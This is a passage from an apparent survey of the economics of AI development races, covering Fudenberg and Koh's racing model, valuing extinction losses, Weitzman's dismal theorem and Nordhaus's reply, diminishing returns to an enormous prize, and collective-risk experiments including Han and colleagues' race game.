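Permanent pacing cannot be stable when it is worth less than mutual racing, even if the firms remember each other's past moves. Either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of mutual racing by developing at full speed, whatever its rival does, so it would never accept less. This rules out permanent pacing below the lower cutoff, but not every other form of cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh's proof that racing is the only outcome there also requires r + λ to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the worked example this threshold is 5, while r + λ is at most 3.5 below the lower cutoff,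 so their proof doesn't exclude other arrangements.

In the middle range, firms with memory can sustain pacing with a grim trigger, a threat to race forever if any firm races. If the disaster rate never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium. The result also holds for many other profit functions, as long as pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every capability level the firms will reach.

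But firms may do better for themselves by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits. Both expect more from this than from pacing if the disaster rate is constant and in the middle range, and r + λ is less than α. With α = 2 and a disaster rate of 0.9, for example, the discount rate must be below 1.1. During its turn, a firm's profit then grows fast enough to outweigh both discounting and the risk of disaster. The threat of permanent racing keeps each firm to its turn. So although patience usually favours pacing, very patient firms may cooperate in taking risks.

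If r is greater than α and safety advances at more than half the firms' top speed, Fudenberg and Koh can still calculate an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. This limit holds in every equilibrium, even when firms remember the past. If one firm pauses, its rival can protect its own profits by waiting for safety to catch up, which also protects the firm that paused. Each firm is therefore sure of a minimum payoff, and no equilibrium can be so risky that a firm would expect less. The limit may be well above the true risk, because the calculation assumes that all the danger comes as late as possible before the given date and none comes afterwards.

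## Extinction and losses without limit

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs two firms their future profits. Human extinction would be a far greater loss, but how much greater depends on whose lives the decision-maker counts.

### Whose loss counts

Governments put a money value on preventing deaths, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) currently uses the $14.2 million figure.

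The table multiplies that figure by the number of people counted. The last column gives the crossover probability, V/(V + D), above which a mutual pause is stable. The prize is $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.

| Whose lives count | People | Shared loss, D | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 340 million | $4.8 quadrillion | 2% |
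| Everyone alive | 8.3 billion | $118 quadrillion | 0.08% |
| Everyone alive, plus 100 times as many future people | 838 billion | $11,900 quadrillion | 0.0008% |

These figures are rough because they apply an American value to the whole world and use a measure meant for small risks to put a price on certain death, which many people would not accept for any amount of money.

A leader who cares only about personal survival has a D of $14.2 million, but the leader's own prize may be small too. If $100 trillion were divided equally among Americans, each would get about $294,000, which gives the same 2% crossover as for the whole country. If victory were worth $1 billion to the leader, the crossover would be about 99%. Counting more people therefore favours restraint only if their share of the loss is larger than their share of the prize, as it is for foreigners and future generations in the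 table.

Leaders may also have more to fear from defeat than their citizens do. Shulman and Thornley observe in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that leaders often have selfish incentives for brinkmanship in a nuclear conflict. Suppose V is 1 and D is 10 for both the leader and the citizens. The citizens expect to survive a rival's victory and set L at −1, so their enmity is 0.18. The leader, who expects to be killed, sets L at −10 and has an enmity of 1.

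In Armstrong and colleagues' race with two teams and a μ of 0.5, teams with the citizens' values would take full precaution, while teams with the leader's values would run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Raising D to 100 would make no difference if the leader also lowered L to −100.

### When the loss is infinite

Some people regard extinction as worse than any finite loss. If D is infinite, an option with a 1% chance of catastrophe and an option with a 90% chance both have an expected payoff of minus infinity. Expected utility cannot rank the two, although almost everyone would prefer the first. It can only rank a risk-free option above risky ones, and a contestant facing a reckless rival may not have one.

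A natural replacement is to minimise the probability of catastrophe and use the other payoffs only to break ties. The ordinary calculation gives the same answer when D is finite but large enough, because it then favours whichever of restraint or racing has the lower risk, however small the difference.

| A contestant whose rival is certain to race | Risk if it holds back | Risk if it races | What the rule recommends |
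|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues' race, with equal states and σ = 0.1 | 12.3% | 15% | Hold back |
| Tan's race, with an equally safe rival | 20% | 20% | Race, for the prize |
| Tan's race, with a rival it thinks less safe | 25% | 20% | Race, to lower the risk |

The rule favours restraint in the top row because the contestant is pivotal, and racing in the bottom row because the contestant believes its own AI is safer.

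Shulman and Thornley describe a winner's curse, in which the developers most likely to deploy a dangerous AI are, other things being equal, those who most underestimate the danger. A developer that is more confident than its rivals that its AI is safe should therefore consider whether it has made a mistake.

The bottom row also assumes that the rival will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that the rival might wait, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to deploy first. The risk is then 22.5% if both rush, 20% if only the contestant deploys, 25% if only the rival does and zero if both wait. Even though the contestant considers its own technology safer than its rival's, holding back gives the lower risk as long as it is at least 11% sure that the rival will wait.

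### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used this fact to argue that rare disasters can dominate economic decisions. Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem. It concerns a society that compares its consumption today with its uncertain consumption about two centuries from now, and it works as follows:

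1. People suffer more from each further fall in consumption. In Weitzman's numerical examples, the utility of consumption C is a constant minus 1/C. Halving C from 1 to 0.5 costs 1 unit of utility, while halving it from 0.01 to 0.005 costs 100. Without a lower limit on consumption, utility falls without limit as C approaches zero.
2. Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, and that everyone knows how wide the curve is. Its tails are thin, meaning that extreme disasters become rarer much faster than they become worse. The expected loss is then finite.
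3. In practice, nobody knows the width of the curve. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, which include few extreme disasters or none.
4. They must therefore average over many possible widths, including some very large ones. The average has fat tails, in which the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size.
5. The harm now grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite.

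For large enough disasters, the harm grows faster with size than the probability falls. If size is the reduction in the logarithm of consumption, and probability falls with the tenth power of size, a disaster of size 20 is about 1,000 times less likely than one of size 10. But an extra unit of consumption is worth 485 million times as much after the larger disaster. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data reverses the result.

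Weitzman avoided the theorem's literal conclusion, that society should sacrifice almost everything today for a little more security later. He set a minimum level of consumption based on how much society values its survival. Under the theorem, the value of future consumption then grows without limit as the value of survival does.

In one of Weitzman's examples, survival is worth 1,000 times current consumption, and society should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of extinction. The same formula gives 33% if survival is worth 100 times current consumption and 98% if it is worth 10,000 times.

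### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem depends on special assumptions. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that its conditions do not hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. A later draft, Nordhaus's *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), illustrates this with a simpler model. The probability of very low consumption c is roughly proportional to c to the power k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Risk aversion is α, where a higher number means that utility falls faster as consumption approaches zero. Expected utility is finite whenever

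α < k + 2.

It is finite if α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but infinite if α is 3.5 and k is 1, so a fat tail alone is not enough to make it infinite.

Nordhaus also asks us to imagine an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, we should pay however small the chance of impact, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus therefore suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as governments put a finite value on preventing a death.

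Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to test how fat the tail is in practice. Large falls were common, especially in poor countries, but the tail did not appear fat enough for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion. This is weak evidence about extinction, because every country in the data survived and could trade with others or receive aid.

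Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that the infinity is easy to remove but the problem behind it is not. Any limit on the loss gives a finite answer, but that answer depends heavily on where we set the limit, as the figures of 33%, 83% and 98% above illustrate. Nordhaus has the better case for treating D as finite, though a finite D may still be too uncertain to give a precise answer.

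### From one decision-maker to a contest

Weitzman's society can reduce its risk of catastrophe by giving up consumption, but a contestant in a race may not be able to, because its rival can cause the catastrophe anyway. Even a society that would give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% risk should give up nothing for a pause that leaves the risk at 0.5%.

Nordhaus makes the related point that the dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be but doesn't include any choice that could change it. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, for example, the damage they might do would be irrelevant to the choice of policy, however large it was. D drops out of Tan's race for the same reason.

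Uncertainty about the size of D does affect a contestant's choice when the contestant is pivotal. In Roussel and colleagues' race, with a prize of 100, a state facing a racing rival should pause if D is at least 890. If the state thinks there is a 90% chance that D is 100 and a 10% chance that D is 10,000, the average is 1,090, so it should pause even though D is probably far below the threshold.

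A very large D also makes small differences in probability decisive. Suppose a contestant loses 14 by holding back, as in the example from Tan's race. If D is 1,000, the contestant should hold back if doing so lowers the risk by at least 1.4 percentage points. If D is a million, a reduction of 0.0014 points is enough, but if holding back raised the risk by that much, the contestant would have a strong reason to race.

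Nobody can estimate the effects of restraint that precisely. A country that pauses might persuade its rival to slow down, or it might let a less careful developer win. As D grows, the decision depends less on the prize and more on which effect is larger, even if the difference is small.

### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to let a tiny probability of a vast loss outweigh everything else. They call doing so fanaticism. The best-known example is Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. One standard reply is that other imaginable gods might punish the same belief. Similarly, someone can always imagine a small chance that pausing AI causes extinction, perhaps by leaving humanity without the technology to stop some other disaster.

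Shulman and Thornley raise a political version of the objection. If the loss of all future generations counts as overwhelmingly bad, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They argue that democratic governments cannot base their policies on this view because voters would not accept such sacrifices.

The case for precaution can also rest on sizable risks to people alive today. Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates of the risks over the next century from AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%). If the danger is spread evenly over time, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

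Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion using a value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per person. In the main calculation, Jones assumes a 1% extinction risk that spending could halve, and counts only people alive today. The best level of safety spending is then 15.8% of national output each year for ten years. The best level can be zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

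This answers the objection for humanity as a whole, but a contestant in a race must consider how much its own restraint lowers the risk. The reduction is 2.7 percentage points in Roussel and colleagues' race, which is not tiny, but it might be tiny for a minor company far behind the leaders.

Ignoring small probabilities creates a different problem, because they add up. A developer that ignored every risk below 0.1% might release 1,000 systems, each with an independent 0.09% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 59%. Weitzman also objects that treating a small, uncertain probability as zero is no more scientific than guessing its size.

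### Extinction risk and impatience

In the models discussed so far, a greater danger of extinction gives contestants a reason to take more care, at least if they are pivotal. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that it can also have the opposite effect, because people who doubt that humanity will survive have less reason to make sacrifices for the future.

Growiec and Prettner compare the risk of extinction with the ordinary risk of death. A selfish person treats the two alike, since either would prevent them from enjoying the future. People who care about their descendants worry less about their own deaths, because their children can enjoy the future instead, but extinction would kill the children too. If the population is constant and people care about their descendants as much as themselves, ordinary mortality does not affect how much they value future benefits,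 while an annual extinction risk of M multiplies the value of next year's benefits by 1 − M.

A benefit 50 years away is then worth 95% of its full value if M is 0.1%, 61% if M is 1% and 8% if M is 5%. The discount depends on the risk people believe they face, so warnings about extinction could make them less willing to pay for precautions that take decades to work.

How much people would give up to avoid extinction can depend heavily on how impatient they are. In one scenario from Growiec and Prettner's earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI raises economic growth to 5% a year. A planner who discounts the future by 3% a year would give up about 58% of consumption to avoid extinction, but one who discounts it by 5% would give up only about 11%.

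Uncertainty about the risk weakens this effect. The online essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that if a high and a low estimate are equally credible, the discount rate should be much closer to the one that the low estimate implies. For example, if M is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, a benefit in 50 years is worth 51% of its full value. If M were certain to be 2.55%, the average of the two, the benefit would be worth 27%.

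Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox. If people believe that a measure such as a pause in dangerous AI development will succeed, they can support it while lowering their estimate of the risk. This exception covers much of what matters in an AI race, because precaution is meant to lower M.

If each year of survival is worth 1, the expected value of the future is 1/M. The table compares a small cut in the annual risk with one that nearly removes it.

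| Annual risk at the start | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 percentage points | Gain from cutting it to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 900 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 990 |

When the danger is high, a small improvement is worth less, because something else will probably destroy the future anyway, while a permanent solution is worth slightly more than it would be if the danger were low. One developer's restraint may resemble the small improvement if its rivals keep racing, and an agreement that ends the race may resemble the permanent solution. Fear of extinction could therefore shift support from acting alone to acting together.

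Whether a danger encourages firms to race or slow down also depends on its source. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, raising the firms' discount rate from 3 to 10 left racing as the only stable outcome. A risk that the firms cannot affect, such as a pandemic, would also push them toward racing, but a risk that comes from their own race gives them a reason to slow down, because pacing removes it.

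## Diminishing returns to an enormous prize

The last section put the prize at $100 trillion, but superintelligence might make its owner thousands of times richer than anyone is today. Economists have a standard reason to doubt that even a prize that large would justify almost any risk: each further increase in wealth does people less good than the one before.

### Why utility can have a ceiling

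Many people who spend $40,000 a year would refuse a coin toss that would either double their spending for life, to $80,000, or halve it, to $20,000, even though the average outcome is $50,000. They are risk averse, meaning that they would accept a lower average in return for certainty. Economists represent this with concave utility, in which each extra dollar of consumption adds less utility than the one before.

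The coefficient γ (gamma) measures how strong this effect is. Economists usually assume that when consumption is c, a little more of it is worth 1/c to the power γ.

| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Certain income as good as the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear utility) | 100% | $50,000 |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 50% | $40,000 |
| 2 | 25% | $32,000 |
| 3 | 12.5% | $27,400 |

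If γ is 2 and consumption starts at 1, the first three doublings of consumption add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to utility. The total gain never reaches 1, however many times consumption doubles. For any γ above 1, the total gain stays below 1/(γ − 1). Under logarithmic utility, every doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69, so the total gain has no limit.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics. But nobody has observed how people value a thousandfold increase in income, so the ceiling is an extrapolation from much smaller changes.

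### Jones's A.I. dilemma

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In the main example, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. The society decides as a single body and has no rival.

The answer depends on v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because their lives get better and an extra dollar matters less to them. The society should stop when v reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

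| γ | Years of use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

A society with logarithmic utility should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while one with a γ of 2 should stop after a few years. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, v would already be above the stopping point of 5, and none of these societies should start. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

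In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would make them more cautious.

### The most risk that unlimited wealth can justify

Now suppose that the AI offers unlimited consumption immediately, in exchange for a single chance δ of extinction. We can find the largest acceptable δ in three steps:

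1. Set today's consumption at 1 and the utility of death at 0, and choose units so that a little more consumption is worth its own amount today. Being alive at today's consumption is then worth v.
2. Unlimited consumption adds 1/(γ − 1), so utility cannot exceed v + 1/(γ − 1).
3. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ)(v + 1/(γ − 1)) is greater than v.

Rearranging the last line gives

δ < 1/(1 + v(γ − 1)).

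When v is 6, the limit is 25% when γ is 1.5, 14% when γ is 2 and 8% when γ is 3. Under logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, which Jones finds unappealing.

The limit is the crossover probability V/(V + D) from the earlier models, with the prize V at its maximum. The shared loss D is v, and V cannot exceed 1/(γ − 1). So however rich victory makes the winner, extinction is at least six times as bad as victory is good if γ is 2, and at least twelve times as bad if γ is 3.

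Jones's own limits for unlimited wealth are lower, at 7% when γ is 2 and 3% when γ is 3. In that version, the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, so extinction would also destroy the benefits of that growth.

Poorer people should accept more risk. When γ is 2, halving someone's consumption lowers v from 6 to 2.5 and doubles the limit from 14% to 29%, while doubling their consumption lowers the limit to 7%. A poor country might therefore gamble on a technology that a rich one would refuse.

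### Two contestants with the same prize

A race adds the possibility of losing to a rival. Suppose that winning multiplies a country's consumption by 1,000, losing halves it and a catastrophe kills everyone. With v at 6, two teams and a μ of 0.6, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that know nothing about capabilities gives these results:

| γ | Utility of a safe victory | Utility of a safe defeat | Enmity | Chance of catastrophe |
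|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,005 | 5.5 | 0.99 | 70% |
| 1 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 0.59 | 49% |
| 1.5 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.35 | 14% |
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.29 | 0% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.31 | 2.5% |

Under linear utility, the prize is so large that defeat seems almost as bad as death. At a γ of 2, the winner is only slightly better off than today and the loser still has a life worth living, so both teams take full precaution. Measured from today's utility of 6, V is 1, L is −1 and D is 6. Full precaution requires a D of at least about 5.7, whereas under linear utility it would require at least about 2,300, and D is still 6.

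The risk rises again when γ is 3, because concave utility also makes people more sensitive to falls in consumption. Above a γ of about 2, this effect outweighs the shrinking value of the prize.

The zero in the fourth row also depends on what the loser keeps. Here are the results with γ at 2:

| Share of today's consumption that the loser keeps | Enmity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | 0% |
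| 50% | 0.29 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.57 | 47% |
| 14% | 1 | 70% |

Both teams take full precaution only if the loser keeps at least 48% of today's consumption. Raising the winner's gain from a thousandfold to a millionfold has almost no effect. A government that wanted to make the race safer could therefore achieve much more by guaranteeing its rival a decent level of consumption after losing than by disputing the value of winning.

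Currie's draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) combines Jones's utility function with Armstrong and colleagues' race model. It assumes that the loser gets a fixed share of the winner's consumption, so faster growth enriches both sides and makes the race less intense. If the loser in the example got 70% of what the winner got, it would be 700 times richer than today, and at a γ of 2 enmity would be almost zero.

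Currie bases this assumption loosely on the Second World War. The defeated countries did not remain subjugated, and by 1980 Japan's output per person was about 77% of America's. But the victor chose to help Japan rebuild, and a country that fears permanent domination would not expect the same treatment.

### Sharing the prize

Diminishing returns also make it easier to agree in advance to share the prize. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that rivals may find it easier than expected to compromise on a fair division, because each addition to people's resources benefits them less than the last.

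Suppose two countries could build the AI together and each become 500 times richer, instead of racing for the thousandfold gain. A country that was sure of winning would give up half of its utility gain from winning by sharing if utility were linear, 10% if it were logarithmic, and only 0.1% if γ were 2.

A country with a 50% chance of winning gains by sharing even if the race is perfectly safe. At a γ of 2, sharing gives it a utility of about 7, while racing gives it an equal chance of 7 or 5, which averages 6. The gain of about 1 is as large as the whole prize. A country with linear utility would gain almost nothing, so only the danger of catastrophe would give it a reason to share.

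### Rank as a prize

People may want to be first as well as rich, and growth cannot make everyone first. If two countries both become a thousand times richer, one will still be richer than the other.

Suppose that coming first adds 1 to a country's utility and coming second subtracts 1, regardless of how much it consumes. With γ at 2, enmity rises from 0.29 to 0.50 and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 40%. If rank is worth 2 instead of 1, the chance rises to 55%. Both values are modest compared with the 6 that each country places on survival, so even a limited concern for rank can undo the effect of diminishing returns.

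In the leading example of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms compete for shares of a prize, and each firm's share depends on its position relative to its rival. If a lead of t gives a firm exp(αt) times its rival's share, two firms with equal technology get half each, and one that advances alone initially raises its profit at a proportional rate of α/2. This rate is the same at every level of technology, so the firms' incentive to advance does not weaken as they progress. They stop only if the disaster rate becomes high enough.

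Some experimental evidence suggests that people dislike being behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* attributes unsafe choices partly to a fear of falling behind, and finds that participants' attitudes to risk alone do not explain those choices. But unsafe development also paid more in that experiment, so the result does not distinguish concern for rank from desire for money.

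Currie doubts that the United States could persuade China not to race by promising enough growth for everyone. China might not believe the promise, or it might care more about power than consumption. A credible guarantee of security and a share of the wealth would help with the first problem but not the second, because only one country can be the leading power.

### Longer lives

Superintelligence might also cure diseases and slow ageing. Jones points out that the ceiling on the benefit from consumption doesn't apply to longer life, because years gained and years lost to extinction are in the same units. If mortality also halved, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk with unlimited wealth would rise from 7% to 30% when γ is 2, and from 3% to 27% when γ is 3.

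These figures discount the future. Giving more weight to later years lowers Jones's limit at a γ of 2 from 7% to 3% if AI does not extend life, because extinction then destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because people also put more weight on the extra years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches an even higher figure by comparing life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then give them more expected years than never launching it, as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

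The 97% figure assumes a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom lets developers wait while safety improves, the best delay is often a few years. It can be longer if the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow. So even people who want superintelligence within their lifetimes may have reason to support a short pause.

In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for considering only people alive today. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The restriction matters a great deal because people not yet born would lose their whole lives if humanity went extinct, but would lose much less from a few years' delay.

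The effect of longer lives depends on who gets them. Suppose that successful AI doubles the length of life and people value every year equally. If winner and loser both benefit, the utilities of victory and defeat both double, so enmity stays at 0.29 in the example with γ at 2. If only the winner benefits, enmity rises to 0.64 and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 53%. If the winner's citizens live 35 times as long, as in Bostrom's main comparison, the chance is 69%. Developers could avoid this extra danger by promising to share medical discoveries, if their rivals believed them.

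### Aims that are hard to satisfy

Some aims have no obvious point at which more resources stop helping. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness could use twice the resources to support twice as many happy lives. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that there is no conceptual limit to the size of a population, and argues that digital minds might also benefit far more than humans from each unit of resources. For someone who counts digital minds' wellbeing equally with humans', utility might stay close to linear in wealth even after an enormous increase.

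Selfish people might also become harder to satisfy. *Superintelligence 28* gives the example of resources that buy more time instead of entertainment that nobody has time to enjoy. If wealth could keep extending life, the value of additional wealth might fall much more slowly than it does today.

Contestants with linear aims are hostile only if they want different things. Two utilitarians who would use the resources the same way have an enmity of zero. If each considers the other's plans worthless, enmity is close to 1, as in the linear row of the race example.

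Such aims do not always favour speed either. Suppose a successful AI would support a flourishing civilisation for a million years, at a constant level of wellbeing. Delaying it by ten years would lose about 0.001% of the value. A joint pause of that length would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by slightly more than 0.001 percentage points.

### Do richer societies buy more safety?

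If wealth makes consumption less important and survival more valuable, growth might eventually make the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger from new technology. At first the planner gives up nothing, and the annual risk of extinction rises as technology advances. Once people are rich enough, the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption, and the risk falls.

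In their example, γ is 1.5, potential consumption grows by 2% a year and the annual risk today is about 0.1%. The risk peaks roughly 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of permanently avoiding such a catastrophe. Safety measures eventually use up so much of the growth that actual consumption grows by only 0.8% a year.

Permanent survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, further consumption remains so valuable that even the best policy reduces the risk too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

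A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually positive and may be high. This is because stopping growth is not safe if a risky technology already exists. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, for example, the chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years is 63%. Growth can bring forward technical solutions and the wealth to pay for safety.

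Spending patterns give the idea some support. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites a dramatic rise in the share of spending that goes to health and a sharp increase in research on alternative energy. But patients who pay for treatment get most of the benefit themselves, while a developer that takes precautions may lose the race, and its rival's choices would then determine the risk.

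Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner has no rival, and *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. Whether it does depends on what the contestants can control. For example, if two countries are in Armstrong and colleagues' race with a μ of 0.3 and a γ of 2, and winning again multiplies consumption by 1,000 while losing halves it, the chance of catastrophe is 47% at today's consumption. If both countries started the race twice as rich, enmity would halve and both would take full precaution.

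Wealth does less to make a race safer if only one side has it. Currie finds that a poorer laggard races harder, because it needs the extra consumption more and values survival less. The leader must then take more risk to stay ahead. In extreme cases, a larger lead makes the race more dangerous, because the laggard's poverty drives it to race more than the difficulty of catching up discourages it.

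In Tan's race, where the shared loss cancels out, rich players would gain less from deploying first, but even a small gain would still make them rush.

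## Experiments on races and shared losses

The race models assume that contestants work out and make the choice that serves them best. When two outcomes are stable, most of the models cannot predict which one real people would reach. Experimenters have studied such situations by paying volunteers according to their own and the other players' choices. In the climate games below, a disaster hurts everyone in the group, whereas only the winner can suffer a setback in the AI race games.

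### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing that money. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

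Each student's fair share of the target is €20. If five students pay that much and the sixth pays nothing, the group misses the target, and the sixth student has the same expected payoff as if nobody had paid.

| Risk of losing the remaining money | Payoff if all pay €20 | Expected payoff from paying nothing | Stable outcomes | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | All pay or nobody pays | 5 of 10 |
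| 50% | €20 | €20 | All pay (only just) or nobody pays | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | Target always missed | 0 of 10 |

The results follow the order that theory predicts, but five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk failed despite a strong incentive to cooperate. If students had to decide only once and the group needed every share, a student who was at least 11% sure that all the others would pay should have paid too.

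At a 50% risk, a small change in the starting position makes cooperation more attractive. In *Avoiding dangerous climate change is possible*, Barrett discusses a later version of the game in which players partway through could expect €17 each by paying nothing more, or be sure of €20 each by paying €2 in every remaining round. Both outcomes were stable, and everyone preferred the one in which the group reached the target.

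### Uncertainty about the loss and about the danger point

Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed about how to act when nobody knows how bad a catastrophe could be. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared that uncertainty with uncertainty about how much effort it takes to prevent the catastrophe.

Four hundred students recruited at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a further sum. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

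| Loss to each student | Chips needed | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Between €10 and €20 | 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| €15 | Between 100 and 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Between €10 and €20 | Between 100 and 200 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the number of chips needed made outcomes far worse, even though the average number needed was still 150.

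The payoffs explain why. When the group needs exactly 150 chips, a student who buys none instead of 15 saves €6 and gives up €0.75 in returns, a net gain of €5.25. Buying is stable once the loss exceeds that amount. The smallest possible loss was €10, so students had the same best response for every loss in the range. The experiment didn't test what people would do if the loss might be above or below €5.25.

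When the group needs somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. With a loss of €15, the buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the return, but pays €1 for each chip after the first ten. Each of these chips is worth €2 to the whole group, so the students were in a prisoner's dilemma. The loss would have to reach €95 before a fully cooperative group became stable.

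The theory predicts that participants would buy nothing, but only about 30% did so. Slightly more bought exactly the ten cheap chips. Even so, 16 of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had a chance of between 7% and 20%, and all four suffered the loss.

Students reliably kept their promises only when doing so was in their interest. When the group knew how many chips it needed, 98% of students bought at least as many as they had pledged. In the two groups that failed, one student fell far short of the pledge. When the number was uncertain, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar experiment, in which communication improved results overall but did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

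The amount of uncertainty also matters. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation succeeds when the range of possible danger points is narrower than a certain width and fails when it is wider. Their results strongly supported this. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, that width would be about 16 chips, far less than the 100 that the students faced. Even so, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people seem to cooperate more when the danger point is uncertain than when there is none.

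AI developers don't know how much precaution would be enough, so their position looks more like the uncertain version. They also have a temptation the students lacked, because a developer that skips precautions may win the race. A student who bought no chips saved some money but didn't take a prize from anyone else.

### Han and colleagues' race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds that temptation in a repeated game that later experiments were based on. Two developers race through a fixed number of steps towards a large prize. In each round, each developer chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs money and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development costs nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The developers also split some income every round, and the faster one gets more.

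Unsafe development can end in a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. The chance of a setback is p for a developer that is always unsafe, p/2 for one that is unsafe half the time, and zero for one that is always safe.

Han and colleagues imagine a large population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more per round. If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. When s is 1.5, there are three ranges:

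- **p below 33%:** unsafe development spreads, and developers are better off that way. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, which is worth the risk.
- **p between 33% and 78%:** unsafe development spreads, although developers would be better off if everyone were safe.
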